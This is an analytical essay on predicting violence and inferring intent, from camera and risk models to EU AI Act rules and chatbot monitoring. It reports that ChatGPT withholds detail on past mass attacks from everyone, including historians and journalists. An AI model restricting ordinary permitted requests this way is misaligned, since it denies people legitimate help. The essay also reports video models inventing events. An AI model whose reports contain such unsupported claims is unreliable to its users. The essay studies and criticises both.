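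Eight studies didn't explain how they had adjusted for the risk level of the people they included, so violent people may have been over-represented. That leaves the AUC unchanged but inflates the predicted probabilities. Suppose half the people in the training data were violent, and the model gives a patient a 90% chance of violence, or odds of 9 to 1. On a ward where 5% of patients become violent, the correct odds are

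9 × 5/95 ≈ 0.47

which is a probability of 32%. Checking calibration would expose the error, but only eight studies reported calibration.

Only three studies reported external validation. The last column of the table shows how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained when it was tested on outside data.

| What the model predicted | AUC in the original data | AUC on outside data | Advantage that survived |
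|---|---|---|---|
| Violent reoffending within six months | 0.85 | 0.69 (another place) | 54% |
| Violent reoffending within two years | 0.78 | 0.68 (another place) | 64% |
| Violent crime by US soldiers | 0.81 | 0.77 (later years) | 87% |
| Violent behaviour, partly from written text | 0.98 | 0.91 (another place) | 85% |

AUC fell the most for the two reoffending models, although they came from the only study that followed every procedure on the checklist. They had at least 42 violent cases per variable, so small samples can't easily explain the drop. The link between people's records and later violence was probably different at the second location. If scores follow bell curves and the threshold flags 10% of harmless people, a fall in AUC from 0.85 to 0.69 reduces the share of violent people flagged from about 57% to 28%.

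The count of three may be slightly low, because the review's list leaves out the 2019 Dutch study of clinical notes, which also found lower AUCs at other sites. Still, Kozhevnikova and colleagues do not recommend using any current model. They also advise researchers to prefer simple statistical methods for ordinary records, because complex methods rarely do better on such data.

Video researchers have more variables and fewer cases. Penchala and colleagues had 443 clips, and an image network turns a single frame into several hundred numbers. Training the network on other images first reduces the risk of overfitting, but it isn't evidence that the finished model works beyond those clips.

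### People who have already made a threat

Prediction becomes much easier when there is already a specific reason to worry about someone. Almond, Zamany and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners*, surveyed 257 people in the United States and Canada who had threatened violence between 2015 and 2020. They left out anyone whose threat came in the same situation as an attack, such as a robber threatening a victim. Of the 257, 133 said they had gone on to commit or attempt physical violence, a base rate of 52%.

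The survey covered eight warning behaviours that threat assessors already look for when judging whether a person of concern will attack. The likelihood ratios below are calculated from the study's counts.

| Behaviour | Violent, of 133 | Not violent, of 124 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching, planning or preparing an attack ("pathway") | 91 | 23 | 3.7 |
| Preoccupation with a person or cause | 89 | 38 | 2.2 |
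| Identifying with soldiers or earlier attackers | 82 | 20 | 3.8 |
| A first, separate act of violence ("novel aggression") | 83 | 19 | 4.1 |
| A burst of activity related to the target | 86 | 21 | 3.8 |
| Telling a third party of the intent | 81 | 17 | 4.4 |
| Desperation, with violence seeming the only way out | 81 | 23 | 3.3 |
| Threatening the target directly | 111 | 91 | 1.1 |

(Most of the paper's printed percentages divide by all 257 participants. It puts the share of violent participants who told a third party at 31.5%, when 81 of 133 is 61%.)

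None of these likelihood ratios is high. The "high risk" label of the court tool COMPAS had a ratio of 4.3, and the imaginary station software had a ratio of 90. But 91 of the 114 people who had planned or prepared (80%) were later violent, because more than half of the whole group was later violent. In the station, a sign with the same likelihood ratio would be right in about one of every 27,000 alerts.

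Threat assessment also uses a different kind of information. Planning an attack or confiding in a friend may leave no trace in someone's face or walk, but an assessor can learn about it from messages, relatives or an interview, and can follow up a week later. Almond and colleagues recommend this, since the peaceful participants also showed two of the eight behaviours on average, compared with more than five for the violent ones. Threat assessment still can't help with someone who gives no sign beforehand or who acts on impulse.

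The exact numbers are uncertain because participants reported their own behaviour years later, in the same survey that asked about their violence, and people who attacked someone may remember more build-up to it. A first act of violence could also be confused with the violence it was supposed to predict. The researchers discarded 88 of 345 responses because people described their relationship to the victim differently at the start and the end. Of the 133 violent participants, 24 reported an actual or attempted homicide, which is surprisingly many for a paid online survey. A study that followed people forward from the day of the threat would provide much stronger evidence.

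### A test that could support deployment

None of the video studies described earlier could justify a hospital or station buying software meant to warn of an assault up to a minute ahead. A test that could justify the purchase would run roughly as follows.

1. Before anyone runs the software, the testers fix the model and its threshold and write down what counts as an assault. An alert is correct only if an assault begins in view of that camera between 5 and 60 seconds later.
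2. They use continuous footage from ordinary days, so that violence is as rare as it will be in use.
3. The software records its alerts without showing them to anybody, and staff work as usual.
4. People who have not seen the alerts identify the assaults.
5. The testers count false alarms per camera-day, which is one camera running for 24 hours. Several alerts about the same person within a few minutes count as one.
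6. They do this at several sites that supplied no training data, and report each site separately.
7. They compare the error rates for different groups of people.
8. They let a simple rule raise the same number of alerts and count how many assaults it would have caught.

Testing on continuous footage from fixed cameras removes most of the shortcuts found in video datasets, such as watermarks and film music. It can't remove the effect of location, because some cameras record far more fights than others. Testers can guard against this by comparing the software with a simple rule, such as raising alerts only at the busiest cameras around closing time, or whenever the noise passes a certain level. If the software caught 15 assaults that the rule missed and missed 10 that the rule caught, chance could easily explain the difference, and a buyer might as well use the rule.

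Step 4 is the most laborious, since nobody can watch every hour of film and staff don't report every assault. Testers could combine staff reports with software that detects fights already under way. If staff reported 70 assaults, the detector found 60 and 50 were on both lists, the two sources would have found 80 in all. If they find assaults independently, the estimated total is

70 × 60 / 50 = 84

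so about four are missing from both lists. The real number is probably higher, because a quiet shove in a corner is likely to escape both.

Comparing a system's error rates across groups requires recording sensitive information about people, which Transport for London avoided doing at Willesden Green station. A sample of people is enough to compare false alarm rates. If a group makes up 10% of passers-by but 25% of the people wrongly flagged, its members are three times as likely as others to be flagged by mistake.

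Step 3 leaves staff no worse off than they were without the alerts, and nobody knows whether the alerts are accurate until the test is over. Many managers would still object, because staff can't act on a hidden alert even when it is correct. If the results are good, a second trial could show the alerts in some randomly chosen weeks and hide them in others, then compare the number of assaults. This would measure whether the alerts prevent violence, which even high sensitivity doesn't guarantee.

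### How many camera-hours

The length of the test depends mostly on how often assaults happen. To estimate a sensitivity s to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the testers need about

n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / d²

assaults. With a margin of 10 percentage points and a sensitivity near 50%, where the uncertainty is greatest, n is 96. The table rounds this to 100.

| Assaults in view of an average camera | Camera-hours needed | Time with 100 cameras |
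|---|---|---|
| One every 1,000 hours, or about six weeks | 100,000 | 42 days |
| One a year | 876,000 | 1 year |
| One every ten years | 8.76 million | 10 years |

A test in violent places is therefore practical. A few emergency departments and nightlife streets could supply 100 cameras. For comparison, the Cannes festival trial covered about 5,300 camera-hours, which would include about five assaults at the highest of these rates. In quiet places the test is close to impossible, so a vendor who sells there is asking buyers to assume that results from elsewhere will apply.

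Measuring the false alarm rate takes far less footage, as the rule of three implies. Suppose that, at the highest assault rate, the software caught 80 of the 100 assaults and raised one false alarm per camera per day. It would raise about 4,200 false alarms during the test, and roughly 1 alert in 53 would be right. For half the alerts to be right, each camera could raise only one false alarm every 52 days.

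If a group commits a tenth of the assaults, estimating the software's sensitivity for that group as precisely as its overall sensitivity would take ten times as much footage. The randomised trial would need about 350,000 camera-hours with alerts and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in assaults.

### What European law bans

The EU AI Act bans a few uses of such software and imposes duties on others that it classes as high-risk, but no European law requires a test like this before the software goes on sale.

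One EU ban covers software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or on assessing personality traits. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines give the example of police predicting terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The ban does not apply to software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

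Most camera systems would probably escape this ban. The Commission's examples of permitted uses include software that classifies "reasonably suspicious dangerous behaviour in a crowd", as long as a person meaningfully reviews the result before anyone acts. The Commission treats such behaviour as an objective fact. That is reasonable for a drawn knife but much less so for a man pacing a platform, because the software has to infer that his pacing is threatening. Testing has to establish whether such inferences are accurate. A police system that flagged people solely because their walk suggested an aggressive temperament would be closer to being banned, since it would be assessing a personality trait.

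The ban also does not usually apply to private companies unless they act for the police or have a legal duty to assess crime risks. For example, it generally does not cover a shop that watches its customers to protect its own business.

A second ban covers software that infers emotions from biometric data at work or in education. Biometric data in this law include gait, voice and typing rhythm as well as the face, but inferences from written text alone are not covered. The Commission reads the ban as covering intentions too. Workplaces include shops and stadiums, so a supermarket may not track its cashiers' moods. But it may use cameras to infer that a customer is about to commit a robbery, provided it has safeguards and does not track employees. In practice the software would have to recognise staff and ignore them.

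An exception covers medical and safety reasons, and a school might invoke it to install software that warns of violent pupils. The Commission interprets the exception narrowly. The use must aim to protect life or health, not property, and must be strictly necessary, with no less intrusive way to achieve the same end. The Commission suggests a written expert opinion on the specific use as one safeguard. An expert would have trouble calling software necessary for preventing assaults without evidence that it can predict them.

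Lawmakers gave scientific doubts as one reason for this second ban. *Recital 44* lists "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" among the main shortcomings of emotion recognition. Reliability, specificity and generalisability are three of the four conditions that Barrett and colleagues set for reading emotions from faces. The recital explains the law but does not itself prohibit anything.

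The bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after they took effect, no authority had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

### Duties from December 2027

Emotion recognition outside work and education is legal but classed as high-risk. So is police software that assesses a person's risk of offending, provided it does not rely on profiling alone. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data and make human oversight possible. The people who oversee a system need the training and authority to overrule it, and must understand automation bias.

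Case law also supports human review. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that when software searches airline passenger records for possible terrorists and serious criminals, a person must check each match individually, using objective criteria, to find the false positives. Such checks work for passenger records because an officer can look up more information about the traveller, which a guard watching strangers on a screen usually can't do.

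The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendments, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition and police risk assessment. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* points out that the new dates apply whether or not the other standards are ready.

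The missing standards matter because the Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and providers to declare their accuracy, but it does not set a minimum or specify a measure. A provider could declare its system's accuracy on a set of clips that were half violent, even if few of the system's alerts in a station would be correct. A standard could instead require providers to report false alarms per camera per day at a realistic base rate.

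### Too weak or too strict

Critics who find the EU AI Act too weak say that it bans emotion recognition only in narrow cases, although its stated reasons include doubts about the science. *In the name of security (against science)* (Caso, 2025) calls this a reversal of the precautionary principle. Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition?* reports similar criticism from an anonymous EU civil servant, who objected that police and migration officers could still use the technology. The article's main example is iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project to detect lies from travellers' faces.

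The criticism that the ban does not cover police is hard to answer. Recital 44 justifies the ban at work and in education partly by the imbalance of power there. On a help page called *Law Enforcement*, the European Commission says that police uses of AI also involve "a significant degree of power imbalance" and can lead to arrest. The scientific doubts are also the same in a police station as in an office. Supporters of the distinction can reply that police have more serious harms to prevent, but that justifies using the software only if it helps to prevent them. France went further than the Act in its Olympic experiment by excluding biometric methods altogether.

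EPIC, an American privacy group, told the Dutch data protection authority that emotion recognition is "categorically flawed" because its goal is probably impossible. This overstates the evidence, since facial expressions and feelings do correlate modestly. But a modest correlation is still a poor basis for stopping a stranger, so EPIC could argue against police use without the stronger claim.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), by contrast, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments only postponed the problem. Michel Valstar, who runs the emotion-analysis company BlueSkeye, has objected that the workplace ban covers harmless products, such as software that trains doctors to be more empathetic (*The ban of the EU's AI Act on emotion AI*, Business Reporter). The Commission's guidelines largely address that example by allowing emotion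 recognition for personal training if the results are not shared with personnel managers and don't affect the person's job.

The ban would probably not stop a hospital from using software to warn nurses about violent patients either. The Commission says call centres may track their customers' anger, though not their employees', and patients are in a similar position to customers. The hospital's supplier would still face the high-risk duties, and a small company may struggle to pay for 100,000 camera-hours of testing. It may also be unable to collect the footage until a hospital agrees to install the software. Regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out AI systems under official supervision, could help. Every EU country should have at least one by August 2027, and a hospital could run the software silently there before the high-risk duties begin that December.

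## AI systems that infer intentions from conversation and behaviour

Chatbot users sometimes write down what they plan to do, which can give the company evidence of their intentions that cameras don't record. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for such plans on ChatGPT. Automated systems scan what users write and flag conversations that may involve violence. Trained staff read each flagged conversation in context and can dismiss it, ban the account or refer the case for deeper investigation. If the company sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", it tells the police.

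In 2025, OpenAI already had reviewers who could report imminent threats to the police, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic voluntarily reported two conversations with its chatbot Claude to police within six weeks, and that the company has published no threshold for doing so.

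These systems work much like camera systems. They detect a cue, score it, and send an alert for a person to check if the score crosses a threshold. But text is a very different cue from a clenched fist, and the reviewer has far longer to think than a guard does.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

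The company has confirmed this. Its vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers had then examined it (O'Leary, 2026). They banned it for breaking the usage policy but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral to police.

People inside OpenAI seem to have disagreed about the decision. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by Edelson, a law firm on the plaintiffs' side, cites the Wall Street Journal's report that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that some wanted to call the Canadian police, but company leaders decided against it. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that police confirmed OpenAI contacted them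 after the attack.

The automated scan worked in this case, and the miss came at a second threshold, which people applied. It is harder to say whether they applied it badly. In June the attack was eight months away, so "not imminent" may have been accurate, and she may not yet have decided to do it. To judge the reviewers fairly, we would need to know how many users had written equally alarming things and how many of them went on to hurt someone. If she was the only one of 1,000 such users who did, the odds were 999 to 1 against violence. If she was the only one of five, the reviewers should clearly have called the police.

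Even at odds of 999 to 1 against the person being an attacker, a referral to police could have been right. Police can find out whether someone has guns, which OpenAI can't, and a visit is a much smaller harm than eight deaths. By the earlier decision rule, a visit is worthwhile at those odds if visiting an attacker prevents, on average, more than 999 times the harm that a needless visit causes. A threshold that requires imminence excludes attacks that are far off, however deadly they might be, so it doesn't allow for this calculation.

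The ban did not stop the attacker from using ChatGPT. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account, which its system for spotting returning offenders had missed. As a result, nobody had connected her later conversations with the ones that had alarmed the reviewers.

O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, with advice from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company refers the account to the police. Under the new criteria, it would refer the June 2025 account. OpenAI also promised Canadian police a direct contact, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

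The new criteria would have caught this attacker, but this is weak evidence that they are good, because referring every banned account would also have caught her. Looser criteria will produce more correct and more mistaken referrals, and OpenAI has not said how many more of each it expects.

Families of victims filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in Northern California. Thirty more plaintiffs, including teachers and students, brought the total to 37 in September 2026 (Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

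OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are, and that the attack raises questions about local police, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools (Weichel (2026), *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Soon afterwards, the province sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities (Moon (2026), *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). If courts hold companies liable for failing to report attackers but not for reporting harmless users, companies will have a strong reason to report many more people.

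### A billion users

Suppose a chat service has a billion users, 100 of whom will attack someone. Its scanner has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. It flags 90 of the attackers and about 100,000 harmless people, so roughly 1 in 1,100 flagged users is an attacker.

The imaginary station software had the same result, although its likelihood ratio was only 90 and this scanner's is 9,000. Attackers are also 100 times rarer here, so by Bayes' rule the two differences cancel out. For half the flags to be right, the scanner could wrongly flag only 90 of the billion people.

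The number of harmless people flagged also depends on whether the false-positive rate applies to each person or to each conversation. If the rate is 1 in 10,000 per conversation, and each user has 100 conversations a year, the scanner would flag about 10 million harmless people at least once a year.

Human review helps more here than at a station. At ten minutes each, 100,000 flags would take about 16,700 hours, or a year's work for eight or nine people, which a large company can afford. Suppose the reviewers refer 80% of the attackers they see and 1% of the harmless people. The police would receive 72 correct referrals and 1,000 mistaken ones, so about 1 in 15 would be correct. That might justify a phone call or a visit. However, the 1% is optimistic if the things that mislead the scanner, such as a convincing chapter of a thriller, also mislead the reviewers.

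In a post of 30 October 2026, OpenAI released its one concrete figure, saying that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September and that these were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the post does not give an earlier figure for comparison, the number of arrests or charges, or the number of users or conversations the referrals came from. Nobody outside the company can therefore calculate what share of the referrals were right.

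One of the two cases OpenAI linked to shows that even outcomes can be hard to interpret. According to a news report that Rijo summarises, Brazilian authorities arrested a farmer they accused of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI had alerted the FBI, which alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is innocent. The boy is alive, but his survival is consistent both with the referral having prevented a murder and with the man never having intended one.

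The lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The objection is reasonable because the replies could show, for example, whether he had been making up a story with ChatGPT.

OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing any particular figures. To make the system testable, the report would have to include the number of flags, bans and referrals, what police found after each referral, and how many attackers had used ChatGPT without being referred. The last figure is the only way to estimate how many attackers the system misses.

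### A written plan compared with a scowl

No camera described so far comes near a likelihood ratio of 9,000, but a written plan might. A plan can name a victim, a weapon and a date, each of which an investigator can check, whereas a scowl doesn't show whom the person is angry with or what they intend to do about it. Many harmless activities make people scowl or walk fast, but few lead someone to spend several weeks working out how to get a gun into a school. Investigators can also consider messages together, and OpenAI observes that a message can seem harmless by itself but worrying as part of a pattern across several conversations.

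Harmless people who write such things may be novelists, historians, people with violent thoughts they would never act on, or frightened people who want to know what an abusive partner could do. OpenAI concedes that its automated systems can flag people "without fully capturing intent or nuance", and gives this as the reason for human review.

The survey of people who had made threats, described earlier, suggests how difficult that review could be. Its strongest indicator of violence, telling a third party about the intention to attack, had a likelihood ratio of only 4.4. The ratio is low because the survey compared violent people with others who had also made threats. The same behaviour would be far stronger evidence among a billion ordinary users, because hardly any of them announce an attack.

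But the scanner's flags already account for most of that advantage before a reviewer opens a file. The reviewer is comparing people who have all written about violence, much like the people in the survey. If the reviewer's best evidence had a likelihood ratio of 4.4, only about 1 referral in 250 would be correct, rather than 1 in 15.

People can change what they say more easily than how they walk. Someone planning an attack can avoid chatbots or pretend to be writing a novel, and news coverage of users being referred to the police may encourage this. People troubled by violent thoughts may also stop mentioning them to a chatbot that could have pointed them to help.

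Even a sincere statement shows only what someone intended when they wrote it. They may drop the plan the next day or form one months after their last message.

### Wants, mistakes and behaviour

AI systems also infer people's goals from their behaviour, usually to help them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer gives the software a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and the software learns to earn a high total. In inverse reinforcement learning, the software instead observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. The method is attractive because nobody can write down everything a person wants.

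Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't settle what someone wants. They describe a person by two hidden things. The reward function R stands for what the person wants. The planner p turns those wants into actions, and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy π, meaning what the person does in each situation:

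p(R) = π

Observed behaviour alone cannot determine both a person's reward function (what they want) and their planner (how they turn wants into actions), because many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour. In fact, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour π, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces π.

Suppose a man swings a bottle at another man's head and misses.

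| What he wants | How he plans | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| To hit the other man | Badly, because he misjudges the distance | Swings and misses |
| To frighten him without touching him | Well | Swings and misses |
| Nothing in particular | He lashes out whenever he is drunk | Swings and misses |

Observing a person for longer may not reveal what he intends. If he misses the person he is aiming at ten times out of ten, he could be missing on purpose to intimidate them, or trying to hit them with poor aim. In Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis, this ambiguity remains even when the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

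One version of it is particularly awkward. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

Behaviour alone cannot distinguish a man who wants to hurt people and plans sensibly from one who wants to protect them but always chooses the action that protects them least.

An observer cannot rule out the second explanation, absurd as it is, by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. Reversing both the wants and the planner lengthens the program very little, so the absurd explanation is about as simple as the sensible one.

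Worse, some of the simplest explanations of the man's behaviour are useless, such as that he wants to do exactly what he does. A realistic account of his wishes, temper and poor aim requires a longer program, so a preference for simplicity counts against it. This part of the argument is not a full proof, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and nobody has settled which languages are reasonable for the purpose.

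An assistant that acts on a wrong guess could do a lot of damage. If it makes no assumptions about how people plan, then whatever it does, some reward function it can't rule out would make its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible choice.

Developers therefore have to add assumptions that they can't learn from watching people. A common one is that people choose better actions more often but make random slips:

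P(action) ∝ e^(value of the action)

Inferring what people want from what they do works for many simple tasks, but it fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. A man who shouts at other drivers every morning and regrets it every evening would appear to enjoy shouting. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, which they take as a sign that humans share assumptions about how behaviour relates to wants. If so, software could in principle use those assumptions too, but someone would have to work out what they are and build them in.

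For violence, the result is a bigger problem for claims about intent than for prediction. An observer who knew exactly what the man with the bottle would do in every situation could predict all his assaults and still not know what he wanted. Even a vendor with perfect alerts would therefore not have shown that its software detects intent, which strengthens the earlier argument about construct validity.

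### One request, three intentions

Software handles this kind of ambiguity by starting with a prior, which is the probability it assigns to each intention before taking the behaviour into account. Suppose a man asks an AI assistant to find out when a woman leaves her office. He may want to surprise her with a present, have court papers delivered to her, or attack her. The invented figures below are for two men who make this request. One is an ordinary user, and a court has ordered the other to stay away from her.

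| Intention | Chance that a man with this intention would ask | Ordinary user, before and after asking | User under a court order, before and after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise her | 5% | 98.99%, then 90.7% | 50%, then 9.1% |
| Deliver court papers | 50% | 1%, then 9.2% | 30%, then 54.5% |
| Attack her | 50% | 0.01%, then 0.09% | 20%, then 36.4% |

An attacker is ten times as likely as a man with a present to make the request, but the ordinary user almost certainly has a present. For the man under the court order, the most likely explanation is court papers, and an attack is about 400 times as probable as it is for the ordinary user. An assistant can't tell the two men apart by the wording of the request, so it would treat them alike if it didn't know about the court order.

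The choice of prior is therefore as important as the evidence. A court order is a fact about this man, but if a developer raised the prior for everyone from a certain neighbourhood, the assistant would treat identical requests differently because of what other people had done. The list of intentions also matters, because a journalist might ask the same question, and software that leaves journalism off its list cannot identify the man as a journalist.

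### What sharper perception would fix

Many of the errors in earlier sections were mistakes about what was on the screen, such as confusing a bucket with a bag. Stronger models should make fewer of these mistakes, but in 2026 researchers still found many in realistic video. *EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from real police body camera footage. The researchers collected 185 hours of public recordings from three American states and the District of Columbia (Princeton Engineering, *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*). Thirty-three students noted whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help.

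The researchers then tested 12 AI models. On one-minute clips, the best were correct about 77% of the time and the worst 11%. The models the article names, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2025, so the best current models may do better.

*From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) reports November tests of newer systems on 27 British body camera recordings totalling 118 minutes. The best system scored 63.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many real events it found with how many of its reported events were correct. Of the events it reported, 13.6% had no support in the recording.

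It also attributed 27.7% of what people said to the wrong kind of speaker, for instance to an officer instead of a member of the public. If someone in a recording threatens to kill another person, such an error could identify the victim as the suspect. Mustafa and Husain chose the recordings as a stress test, and most came from news outlets, so the figures don't show how the system would perform on routine footage.

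Researchers can check errors like these against the recording and count them, and developers can reduce them. The Princeton team attributes the errors to training videos that are staged, well lit and clear, and says that models have not yet improved substantially on real body camera footage. Models have improved faster on some other tests, including the UCF-Crime videos described earlier.

Better perception raises the likelihood ratio only up to a limit. Let x be the share of attackers who show a cue, such as pacing with clenched fists, and y the share of harmless people who do. Let a be the chance that the software reports the cue when it is there, and b the chance that it reports the cue when it isn't. Then

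likelihood ratio = [ax + b(1 − x)] / [ay + b(1 − y)]

Suppose 60% of attackers and 2% of harmless people pace with clenched fists. If the software detects this cue 75% of the time when it is present and reports it 5% of the time when it is absent, an attacker is about 7.3 times as likely as a harmless person to trigger an alert. With perfect detection, the ratio is 60% divided by 2%, or 30. In the station, this would raise the share of correct alerts from about 1 in 13,600 to about 1 in 3,300. No better camera or model could improve on that with the same cue, because the remaining false alarms are for harmless people who really are pacing with clenched fists.

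Better perception cannot reveal an intention that has left no trace in the recording. Gonzalez Saez-Diez told Princeton Engineering that a model might report a fight or a gun, but that working out who is to blame is "a human problem, not a technical one". That is right about a model that has only the clip, but it may be too pessimistic about future models, which could also use witness statements or earlier footage.

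### What more context could add

The best argument for stronger models is that they can combine many cues. A model that can read a year of messages, follow who knows whom and understand jokes may find evidence that cameras don't record. Several moderately informative facts can together overcome a very low base rate, just as several independent tests can.

Take the man who asked when a woman leaves her office. Suppose his request is 10 times as likely from an attacker as from someone harmless. He has also written for months that she deserves to suffer, which is 200 times as likely from an attacker, and has booked a taxi to her office for that hour, which is 20 times as likely. The combined ratio is

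10 × 200 × 20 = 40,000

If 100 of a billion users are attackers, the odds of an attack rise from about 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 250. That is still small, but high enough for someone to take a careful look.

The multiplication fails if one harmless cause explains several of the facts. A novelist could easily produce both the question about office hours and the months of hateful messages, so together they should count for less than 10 times 200. The taxi is more useful evidence because a novelist has little reason to book it. A stronger model should be good at noticing when facts share a harmless explanation, as experienced threat assessors already do. But nobody has published the error rates of a chatbot company's scanner, so it is unknown how much context helps in practice.

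Some AI systems already have access to this much context. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents called dots that work across whatever apps the user connects to them. A company that used such access to look for attackers would have to examine the private lives of nearly a billion harmless people to find 100 dangerous ones. More context can therefore make each alert more likely to be correct while making the search much more intrusive.

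### Acting when the intention is unclear

If AI systems will often be unsure what someone intends, their designers have to decide how the systems should respond in unclear cases, such as when a man types late at night that he could kill his brother.

The system could report its uncertainty, since a reviewer who sees "about 1 in 1,000" will probably respond more sensibly than one who sees "threat detected". But that probability is hard to check. If 1,000 people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking someone, there is a 37% chance that none of them does, so a company would need to follow tens of thousands of flagged people to know whether its estimates were calibrated. Companies also rarely learn what happened to users they didn't report.

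A chatbot could also ask the man what he means. Asking takes little effort and works very well when the person has no reason to lie, as when an assistant asks which of two colleagues should get an email. The man may explain that his brother ate the last of the cake, and an upset man may welcome the question. But an attacker can lie, so a reassuring answer should lower the estimated probability of violence only slightly. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the answer is one more piece of behaviour, and the system still needs an assumption about the man's honesty to interpret it.

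A third option is not to judge intentions at all. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. This rule doesn't depend on reading intentions correctly. However, it also restricts historians and journalists who have good reasons to ask, and it does nothing about an attacker who needs no information. Declining to judge the man's intentions towards his brother would similarly spare him a mistaken report, but his brother would get no warning if the man intended violence.

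Finally, the system can choose responses that do little harm if it is wrong. OpenAI says ChatGPT will answer more cautiously after warning signs, will be able to end a chat in which someone fixates on violence, and may temporarily pause the account if this keeps happening. Bot Mutiny notes that the company has not defined those warning signs. A mistaken pause is annoying but reversible, unlike the 54 days a man spent in custody.

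Even mild responses are worthwhile only if they prevent some harm. Ending a chat by mistake usually does little damage, but an attacker can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did after her ban. Abruptly closing a chat may also harm a lonely person in distress more than a designer expects.

These responses can also be used in sequence. A chatbot could ask a question first, restrict dangerous information if the answer is worrying, and pass the case to a person, who looks for different evidence before calling the police. This takes hours or days, so it can't help a guard who has two seconds before a punch. Reviewers at OpenAI had eight months between banning the Tumbler Ridge account and the attack, although they could not have known they had that long.

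Agents that act on a user's behalf can avoid some guesses about intentions by getting permission in advance. Users of dots set rules for what the agent may do on its own, and a separate check takes place before it acts. A rule such as "never send money without asking me" protects users even if the agent misunderstands what they want. This approach works because the user is trying to be understood, so it offers little help with someone who is hiding a plan to hurt people.
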